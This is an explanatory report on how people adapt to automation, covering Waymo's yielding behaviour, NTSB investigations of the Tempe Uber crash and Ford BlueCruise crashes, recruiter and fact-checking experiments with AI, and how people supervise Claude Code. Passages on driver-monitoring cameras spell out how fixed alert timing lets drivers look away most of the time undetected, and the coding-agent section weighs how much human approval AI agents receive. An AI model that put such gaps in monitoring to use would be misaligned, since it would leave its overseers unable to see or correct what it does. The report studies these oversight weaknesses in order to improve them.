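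Waymo's cars do not always yield to pedestrians. In December 2024, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested them at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he took one step off the curb and waited, more than 20 times. The cars stopped about three times in ten, and he could not work out why they stopped only in some cases. The test involved one man at one crosswalk, and he did not count how often human drivers stopped. With 20 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

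Waymo explained that its software looks for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward movement, and that one of its cars might not stop if the cars next to it don't. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for people in a crosswalk, whatever the software predicts. He also complained that a computer could not get a meaningful traffic ticket in California, according to Ionescu (2024) in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies the safety of automated cars, thought Waymo's cars should stop conspicuously to encourage human drivers to do the same.

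Fowler could make the cars stop by darting into the street. If that is generally true, the software rewards pedestrians for not checking whether a car is slowing down, because someone who steps off the curb and checks has to wait, while someone who walks straight out goes first. A car that stopped for both would be easier to exploit, but it would not reward people for skipping the check.

Clearer signals could help careful pedestrians. Waymo (2024) says its cars display icons on the roof sensor dome to show pedestrians that the car is yielding. The Leeds experiment suggests that people will come to rely on such a signal, so it has to be right almost every time.

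### Waymo's more assertive driving

During 2025, people in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's cars were driving less politely. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that accelerated as soon as the light turned green, and one that began to move as soon as a pedestrian had passed in front of it. The police stopped another for an illegal U-turn.

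Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for Waymo to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get past, as a human driver would.

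WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw a Waymo creep forward at a crosswalk before the pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo said it wanted its cars to blend in and be more predictable. Its argument that assertive cars are easier to predict is plausible for the drivers behind, who are used to human driving and may be surprised by a car that stops without an obvious reason. It is less convincing for pedestrians, who could more easily predict a car that always waited.

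The change may discourage people from exploiting the cars, because a pedestrian can no longer be sure that a car will wait. But neither Waymo nor Bindley describes it as a way to keep people alert, and nothing suggests that the cars choose at random whether to yield.

Critics object that the cars break rules that protect other people. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarizes a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians and close calls with schoolchildren and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. When its cars repeatedly broke the rules around school buses in Austin, the company said they had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, answered that a good average does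 not excuse exposing children to a danger the company could avoid.

The crash figures don't yet show whether assertive driving has made the cars less safe. The institute's data end in 2024. Waymo's own figures run to the end of 2025 and show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, but they cover the company's whole history. Only about a quarter of those miles date from after September 2025, so a moderate increase in crashes in those last months would hardly change the overall figure.

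### How closer interaction and fewer crashes fit together

Like the Texas figures on crash-avoidance systems, Waymo's crash figures already include the effect of any extra risks people take. Waymo estimates that its cars have 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Suppose the reduction would have been 96% if pedestrians had behaved as before, but they doubled their risky crossings in front of these cars. These crashes would then be twice as common as expected, but still 92% less common than with human drivers, and the offset share would be about 4%. Nobody knows the real expected reduction, so the figures are equally compatible with pedestrians not having changed their behavior at all.

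The same reasoning applies to drivers who cut in 2 meters closer. Waymo's cars slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after someone cut in, while human drivers slowed by 1.4 km/h. If the car slows to restore the distance, its passengers lose a little of the time that the other driver saves. For now, the evidence that people get closer to automated cars is weaker than the evidence of fewer crashes. Some of the closeness may come from how automated cars drive, and nobody has linked it to additional collisions.

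Crash rates per mile don't capture other problems with driverless cars. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* points to cars that park in bike lanes, block emergency vehicles and add traffic by driving around empty. The added traffic alone could hardly cancel the safety gain, because a fleet with 68% fewer crashes per mile would have to drive about three times as far to have as many crashes.

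A more serious gap is that the institute counted only crashes that involved a Waymo. If pedestrians who get used to stepping out in front of Waymos start doing the same with human-driven cars, police will record the resulting crashes as ordinary ones, which will make human drivers look worse in the comparison.

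## Crash investigations and road studies of drivers who supervise automation

Most cars that can steer themselves still need a driver who watches the road and takes over when the system fails. This driver has the job of catching the machine's mistakes, unlike a pedestrian in front of a Waymo.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with an experimental driving system and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

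| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
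| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Its software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it never identified that she was crossing. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

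Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried about false alarms. They had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking system, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. With that system off, Uber relied on the operator to prevent the collision.

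The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

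Her record fits that description. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She missed the later problem, which came without an alert. In the laboratory, people miss failures mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and she had brought such a task with her.

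But the operator had started the show before the car reached a public road, and the evidence would be the same if she would have watched television in any car. Investigators would have to compare this trip with her first weeks on the job to find out whether she had become complacent. Every Uber test car had a camera facing the operator, but investigators found no sign that the company had ever reviewed video of her driving.

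The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It rarely checked the videos unless someone had reported a problem, so this count is a poor measure of how common phone use was.

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, removed the second person and used the freed staff to run more cars. This resembles Peltzman's driver, who responds to a safer car by driving faster. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. When testing resumed, Uber brought back the second person and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

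### Two crashes in hands-free mode

Many cars now offer partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it. Ford's version, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways as long as a camera detects that they are looking at the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In both, a Ford using BlueCruise at night hit stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph. Three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, although in each case the car ahead had just swerved to avoid the same obstacle.

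The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. That explanation is more convincing for the San Antonio crash, where the driver was sober and kept looking at his navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using her phone, and driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, so she might have crashed in an ordinary car too.

Ford could have foreseen the failure, because it had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range, the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. A driver who had seen the car slow behind moving traffic for months could easily assume that it would also slow for a stopped car. The NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor, but someone can use BlueCruise every day, and relax because it behaves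 predictably, without ever discovering what it does in this situation.

### What investigations can't count

Crash investigators can establish what happened second by second, but they see only the failures that nobody caught. Suppose a system fails 1,000 times and drivers catch 990 of the failures. The other ten cause crashes, all involving a driver who did not react. If the system had failed 20 times and drivers had caught ten, the crash reports could look the same. Investigators also do not see the crashes that the automation prevented.

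Drivers do catch failures. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's partial automation, who often described taking over because they expected the car to make a mistake. Some said the system disengaged itself after they failed to monitor it. Nordhoff recruited the interviewees through online communities, many of them for Tesla owners, so these drivers may be more attentive than typical drivers or more eager to appear so.

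Investigators sometimes have to infer inattention from the crash itself. In some earlier cases, NTSB concluded that drivers had disengaged based on their failure to respond to an obvious hazard. Merritt and colleagues warned about this circular reasoning. The Tempe and San Antonio findings are stronger because cameras recorded where the drivers were looking.

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, while most other carmakers had reported fewer than 32 each.

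These counts do not show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, but Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB called. NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how many miles people drive with the systems on. NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make carmakers report that mileage, and in 2026 it still considered NHTSA's response unacceptable.

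Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) avoided these problems by comparing whole groups of cars. According to the NTSB, they compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance systems, such as automatic emergency braking. The partially automated cars did not have lower crash rates, and the researchers concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

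Complacency cancelling a safety benefit is only one possible explanation for this result. Automated steering may prevent few crashes that the other systems don't already prevent, or drivers may use it too rarely to affect the total. If they used it for 10% of their miles and it prevented 20% of crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by only 2%, which researchers could easily miss. The cars were also from model years 2013 to 2019, so the comparison provides little evidence about newer systems.

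### Drivers' attention over a month

Researchers have lent people cars and recorded their behavior for several weeks to see whether drivers become less attentive as they get used to a system. In one study, people drove with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers but requires hands on the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers had become more than twice as likely to seem disengaged by the end of a month. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Adaptive cruise control, which only manages speed and distance, had a smaller effect.

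The twelvefold increase is less alarming than it seems, because drivers with automated steering can let go of the wheel and still watch the road. People rarely let go in an ordinary car because it would soon drift out of the lane. The doubling of disengagement over the month is better evidence of a change in attention, though some of it may have come from drivers getting used to the cameras.

A later Volvo study found a less consistent pattern. It followed 29 volunteers for four weeks, according to the trade publication Electronics360. Reuters' *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that people checked phones and ate sandwiches while the system was on. Some drivers did more of this as they became comfortable with the system, but others were distracted from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation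 systems* reports that one group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month. These drivers can't have learned to relax from weeks of watching the system work. They may have trusted it in advance, or seen a chance to do something else.

Drivers also choose when to turn the system on. If they use it mainly on clear, straight highways, where they would be more likely to pick up a phone even without the system, a comparison with manual driving exaggerates its effect on phone use.

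Other research that the NTSB cites suggests that smoother automation makes the problem worse. Drivers did considerably more unrelated activities when using a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than when using an older one from the same carmaker. This is the closest that road studies have come to the laboratory comparison of steady and changing reliability. But the newer system also required less work from drivers, which gave them more opportunity to do other things.

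In an IIHS survey of owners of cars with partial automation, the share who were comfortable treating their system as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more unrelated activities at the wheel.

### Shorter gaps after the automation is off

Automation may also affect how people drive once they take over again. Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, tested this in a driving simulator in Leeds. The 28 people in their analysis first followed another car manually. The automation then followed a car for them, at a time headway of 1.5 seconds in some drives and a very short 0.5 seconds in others. After each automated drive, they followed a car manually again.

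Average manual headway fell from 3.78 seconds at the start to 2.7 seconds after automation, which put drivers about 19 meters closer to the car ahead at the test speed of 40 mph. During the automated drives, half of the participants were free to watch the road, while the others played a game on a screen. Both groups shortened their headways by about the same amount.

The overall drop in headway is weak evidence that automation made drivers follow more closely. Everybody did the manual drive first, and no comparison group drove manually throughout, so drivers may have followed more closely because they had become used to the simulator. The difference between the two automated headways is more convincing, because the researchers varied their order. Drivers shortened their own headway by 1.25 seconds after the automation had followed at 0.5 seconds, and by 0.9 seconds after it had followed at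 1.5 seconds. Some of the automation's behavior therefore seems to have carried over into their own driving, even though 84% of participants did not consider the 0.5-second headway safe.

Drivers did not seem to notice the change in their headways, since their answers about whether the automation had changed their driving did not match the measurements. But they were not asked directly whether they were following more closely than at the start.

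The new headways were not dangerous in themselves. Louw and colleagues cite a normal range of 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, so participants still kept more distance than most drivers do. The study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. If it persists in real traffic, it could cause crashes that nobody links to automation, because carmakers have to report a crash only if the system was in use shortly before it.

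Evidence on whether adaptive cruise control makes people speed is mixed. Of the earlier studies Louw and colleagues review, one found that drivers went faster after using it, one found that experienced users drove more slowly, and one found no change. Carmakers can also make speeding easy. Ford's system could adjust the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers could set it to let the car go up to 20 mph over that limit, or use BlueCruise with this feature turned off.

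### Driver monitoring and predictable alerts

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them and sounding an alert when they seem distracted. The older method checks for force on the steering wheel. This is a poor measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message. It also doesn't ensure that drivers hold the wheel. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car's automation had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

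In an IIHS study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month, and many quickly learned the timing of the attention reminders. IIHS President David Harkey said drivers who are trained to think attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that. Nordhoff cites research in which Tesla drivers manipulated the wheel to appear attentive.

These drivers were exploiting a predictable system, much as pedestrians exploit a car that always stops. The alert is meant to remind them to watch the road, but once they know when it will come and what turns it off, they can respond to it without watching the road. Carmakers may then see fewer serious warnings and wrongly conclude that drivers are paying more attention.

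Cameras that track the driver's eyes measure attention more directly, but their fixed rules make them predictable too. Ford's system sounded an alert after the driver looked away for five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver who knew this could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96% of the time, without triggering an alert. At 75 mph, a car travels about 160 meters in 4.8 seconds.

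The San Antonio driver came close to this pattern, though nothing suggests he was doing it on purpose. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and the system classified him as attentive throughout. It had warned him twice in the preceding half minute, most recently eight seconds before the crash. The alerts got him to look back at the road, but he then looked away again. He looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

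Investigators of the Philadelphia crash found that the driver-monitoring camera could miss phone use. When they had someone hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel, the camera recorded that person as looking at the road.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating program, has stricter rules. They require a car to warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets that total. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the ten-second limit unless he had looked at the road for two seconds at some point. A driver who learned this rule could still avoid every alert while looking away 59% of the time, by repeatedly looking away for 2.9 seconds and then back for two. But each look at the road would be long enough to notice a stopped car, unlike a 0.2-second glance.

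The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States had no comparable standard in March, when NTSB published its report and urged NHTSA to require one. NTSB also asked Ford to detect repeated short distractions and to tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. Drivers may look at the road more without noticing more, so researchers would have to compare crash rates between cars that differ only in their monitoring to find out whether such changes prevent crashes.

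Another approach is to keep the driver involved in steering. Some systems let the driver steer along with the automation, which holds the lane less precisely. Research that the NTSB cites found that this improves engagement, perhaps because drivers can feel that the steering is imperfect. It requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so it doesn't help with hands-free systems.

Better emergency braking would protect people even when the driver isn't watching. From September 2029, NHTSA will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and to at least start braking at speeds up to 90 mph. NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph, roughly the speed in the San Antonio crash, would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In a study of American crash data that NTSB cites, the estimated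 risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

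## Field experiments and usage records of people working with AI

Unlike drivers, office workers who rely on an AI rarely risk injury when it is wrong. Their software also records details such as how long they look at each case and whether they follow the AI's advice.

### Why better AI could lead to worse decisions

In a working paper from 2022, Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who has to decide whether an applicant is good enough to interview. An AI gives each applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1, and *a* stands for the AI's precision. If half of all applicants are good, the probability that this one is good is

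*P* = *s*^(*a*−1) / (*s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)).

With *a* = 1, *P* is always one half and the score is useless. As *a* grows, *P* moves toward 0 or 1. The recruiter can choose the more likely answer or study the application, which takes effort *C* but always reveals the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1, studying is worth 1 − *C*, so the recruiter studies only applications with *P* between *C* and 1 − *C*.

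With *C* = 0.1, for example, the recruiter follows the AI whenever it leaves no more than a 10% chance of error. The model then gives these results:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications the recruiter doesn't study | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

As the AI gets more accurate, wrong decisions first become more common because the recruiter studies fewer applications, then less common because the AI is hardly ever wrong. The recruiter is behaving sensibly throughout, since the saved effort matters more to them than the lost accuracy. The employer, who wants correct decisions and doesn't have to review the applications, is slightly worse off with the 85% AI than with the 75% one.

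This result depends on the assumption that a recruiter who puts in effort is always right. Dell'Acqua calls this a simplification and expects the basic conflict to remain without it. But if careful study often leads to the wrong answer, a recruiter who skips it and relies on a good AI loses much less, or even gains.

### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 professional recruiters hired through an online platform. Each judged 44 applications for a software job by the applicant's mathematical ability alone. The applications were based on people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so the correct judgments were known. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

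The experiment randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI, with an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or with one that was almost always right. Those with an AI knew its accuracy. They judged four applications without it and eight with it, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which they received no feedback.

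| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

The evidence is weak for the paper's best-known conclusion, that recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). On a 10-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the gap was about 0.2 points and borderline statistically significant.

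The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't fit the model well. In the model, a recruiter without AI should study every application, so any useful AI should save time. But recruiters with the 75% AI took 50% longer than those with no AI, and those with the 85% AI took only 7% less time, which could be chance. "Falling asleep" is therefore a misleading description of the recruiters with the better AI, who spent about as long on each application as those without any. The recruiters with the worse AI were the unusual group. They didn't open significantly more of each application, so they may have spent the extra ten seconds weighing the AI's advice against their own impression.

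The averages also give a rough estimate of how many of the AI's errors recruiters caught. In 100 applications, the 75%-accurate AI made 25 errors. Recruiters followed it 53 times and were right 75 times, so they must have repeated about one of its errors and overruled about 23 of its correct recommendations. With the 85%-accurate AI, they repeated about 7 of its 15 errors and overruled about 18 correct recommendations. Recruiters with the less accurate AI therefore repeated far fewer errors but overruled more correct recommendations, and made about the same number of mistakes in total.

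This doesn't prove that the better AI made recruiters less vigilant, because its errors may have been mostly ones that even an attentive recruiter would miss. People who were wrong 28% of the time on their own would not normally catch 24 errors out of 25, so the worse AI probably erred on applicants whom recruiters found easy to judge.

According to Dell'Acqua, these effects came mainly from experienced recruiters. Among those who said they had considerable experience, the 75% AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the 85% AI by 1.0. Among the others, the 75% AI raised it by 0.4 points and the 85% AI by 2.5. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the perfect AI, presumably because they overruled it more often. But each group had only about a dozen less experienced recruiters, so these comparisons are even less certain than the main result.

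Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the 85%-accurate AI would have done better without the recruiters, who brought accuracy down to 74%. The recruiters relied on it too little on this task. He also notes that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. The better AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have responded to this wording more than to the percentages. Collins expects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

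Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the experiment, although the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua did postdoctoral research, counts it among its foundational work. The experiment is best read as an early result about effort.

The experiment varied the AI's accuracy, not its predictability. Each AI's accuracy stayed the same throughout, and recruiters could not foresee which recommendations would be wrong, apart from a hint that the mistakes involved close calls. The results are therefore not evidence that a less predictable AI with the same accuracy would keep people more alert. Dell'Acqua suggests that employers may sometimes want a less accurate AI, but this adds errors in the hope that people will catch them. Telling recruiters what kinds of applicants the AI misjudges could direct their attention to the right cases without adding errors.

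### When people know how sure the AI is

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people this kind of information. Participants earned money for accurately judging whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and they could search the web. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants could therefore foresee which of the AI's judgments were likely to be wrong. This is close to the measure of predictability that Rabanser and colleagues use for AI agents.

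In the second of two experiments in the paper's August 2026 version, about 2,000 participants each judged some statements with the AI's probability and some without it. Seeing the probability reduced the share of statements they consulted outside sources for from 69% to 63%, and the average time from 48 to 45 seconds. Effort fell by about 8 to 11%, depending on the measure.

People mostly saved effort where the AI gave a confident rating, which is a sensible way for a supervisor to divide limited time. They spent 7 seconds less on statements it rated more than 75% likely to be true, 4 seconds less on those it rated below 25%, and only about a second less on those in between.

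Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the lost effort lowered the accuracy of people's own judgment, excluding the AI's contribution, by only 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated as probably false. Seeing the AI's probability raised the accuracy of people's final answers from 68.9% to 72.3%. If the 0.1-point loss carried over fully to those answers, the offset share would be about 3%. This figure is rough because the estimate assumes that time, searches and reported use of sources capture all relevant effort.

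Overconfidence lowered accuracy more. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, slightly more often than people who could see its probabilities. When its confidence was very high, people would have done better to copy its answer. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that removing people's excessive confidence in their own information would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The best arrangement they tested used the AI's answer when its confidence was high and left the other cases to people, which gave 74.9% accuracy.

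In the recruiter experiment, the better AI reduced recruiters' time by 7% compared with having no AI, almost the same as the 8% reduction in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to. Agarwal and colleagues contrast the modest loss of effort in their experiment with a loss of nearly 40% among recruiters, but that figure compares recruiters who had the better AI with those who had the worse one.

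In the fact-checking experiment, people who could see where the AI was likely to fail saved most of their effort for those cases. This is encouraging for predictability, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because it had no group that saw the AI's answers without trustworthy probabilities.

Better AI also leaves people less to contribute. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would be right 86.4% of the time with web access. The best arrangement would still assign about 14% of the statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so a decline in human effort would hardly affect the results on this task.

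### Physicians and wrong advice

A chatbot usually gives no reliable probability that its answer is correct, and a wrong answer can sound as plausible as a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 that tested how physicians in Pakistan handled such errors. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free advice. The other received advice in which the researchers had inserted serious errors, affecting three of the six cases according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

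About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the AI. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. If the correct advice helped both groups equally, the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, where the groups' scores would have differed by about 23 points. Physicians evidently did not catch all of the errors, despite their course on AI.

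The 23-point gap between physicians' scores with correct advice (85%) and with wrong advice (62%) doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because the trial had no group that worked without AI. If physicians on their own would have scored 75% on the three cases in question, the benefit of good advice would account for 10 points of the gap and the harm from bad advice for only 13. The trial also can't show that reliability made physicians complacent, because it didn't vary how often the AI had been right before. It measured how well people resist wrong advice from an AI that errs in half of the cases, which is unlike an AI that people have learned to trust.

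A uniform tone could contribute to this problem. If a chatbot gives every answer in the same orderly format and with the same confidence, people can predict what the answer will look like but not whether it will be correct. They may mistake a familiar style for steady accuracy. Schuff and colleagues' experiment makes this plausible, because when a text classifier became less predictable, participants didn't feel that it had.

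The medical trial fits this explanation but doesn't test it. Physicians may have accepted the errors because the cases were hard or because checking took too long. To test the explanation, researchers would have to give people the same wrong diagnosis in different styles and count how many catch the error. For example, the AI could always sound confident with one group but sound hesitant with another when the evidence is weak.

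### Supervising coding agents

People who use a coding agent supervise many small actions instead of a single answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code needs permission before it runs commands or changes files, but users can have everything approved automatically. They can also interrupt it while it works.

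People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

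Approving fewer actions by hand could be an improvement, because people who face many approval requests tend to stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". If an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, a user who approves every action by reflex might notice one of the harmful ones, while a user who approves nothing by hand but watches for signs of trouble might notice four. The second user would look more careless in the approval records but would protect the project better.

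The records don't show that this happens, because Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions users missed. Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. A higher rate per turn also may not mean more interruptions for the same amount of work. If experienced users' turns contain twice as much work as newcomers' turns, their 9% per turn is equivalent to about 4.5% for the same work, slightly less than the newcomers' 5%.

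Anthropic mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which require more correction, and new users may approve actions by hand simply because that is the default. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to separate that difference from learning.

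When the company's own staff used the agent, however, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have stepped in less often because less went wrong. They may also have stopped noticing problems, though the higher success rate makes that less likely.

Less supervision of complicated work would be more worrying. In data from other companies' agents built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The lower involvement may be unavoidable, because approving each step is less practical when a task has many steps. However, Anthropic used its own AI to classify the actions, and could not see checks people made later, outside the recorded exchange.

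Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action an AI takes, because such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument is reasonable for software, which people can test before they release it. It is weaker for work that only an expert can check. Even in software, people can run tests and still miss defects, as happened in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

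Automatic approvals may have risen in these records because the agent became more predictable to users or because it became more reliable. With practice, users learn what the agent will do in a given situation, but Anthropic also improved the product over the same months. Only an experiment that held the agent's error rate constant could separate the two effects.

### Reviewing code when output doubles

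Programmers usually have a colleague review a change before adding it to a shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its developers' output with AI. The study covers 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

By April 2026, the average developer at the company was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labeled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. In their strictest comparison, He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 46% to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, so the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused.

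Human review didn't keep up, and the share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that reversed an earlier one, which developers do when something has gone wrong, did not rise.

Developers reviewed and commented on more changes than before, but the percentages fell because the total number of changes grew faster. For every 100 changes before, there were now 310. People reviewed about 211 of these, compared with 89 before, and commented on about 65, compared with 39. The number that went through without any person reviewing them rose about ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

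Workload explains this better than complacency does. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to handle. If reviewers had relaxed because they trusted AI, they would probably have been less thorough with AI-authored changes than with others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-authored changes were about as likely to receive human review as the others. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review.

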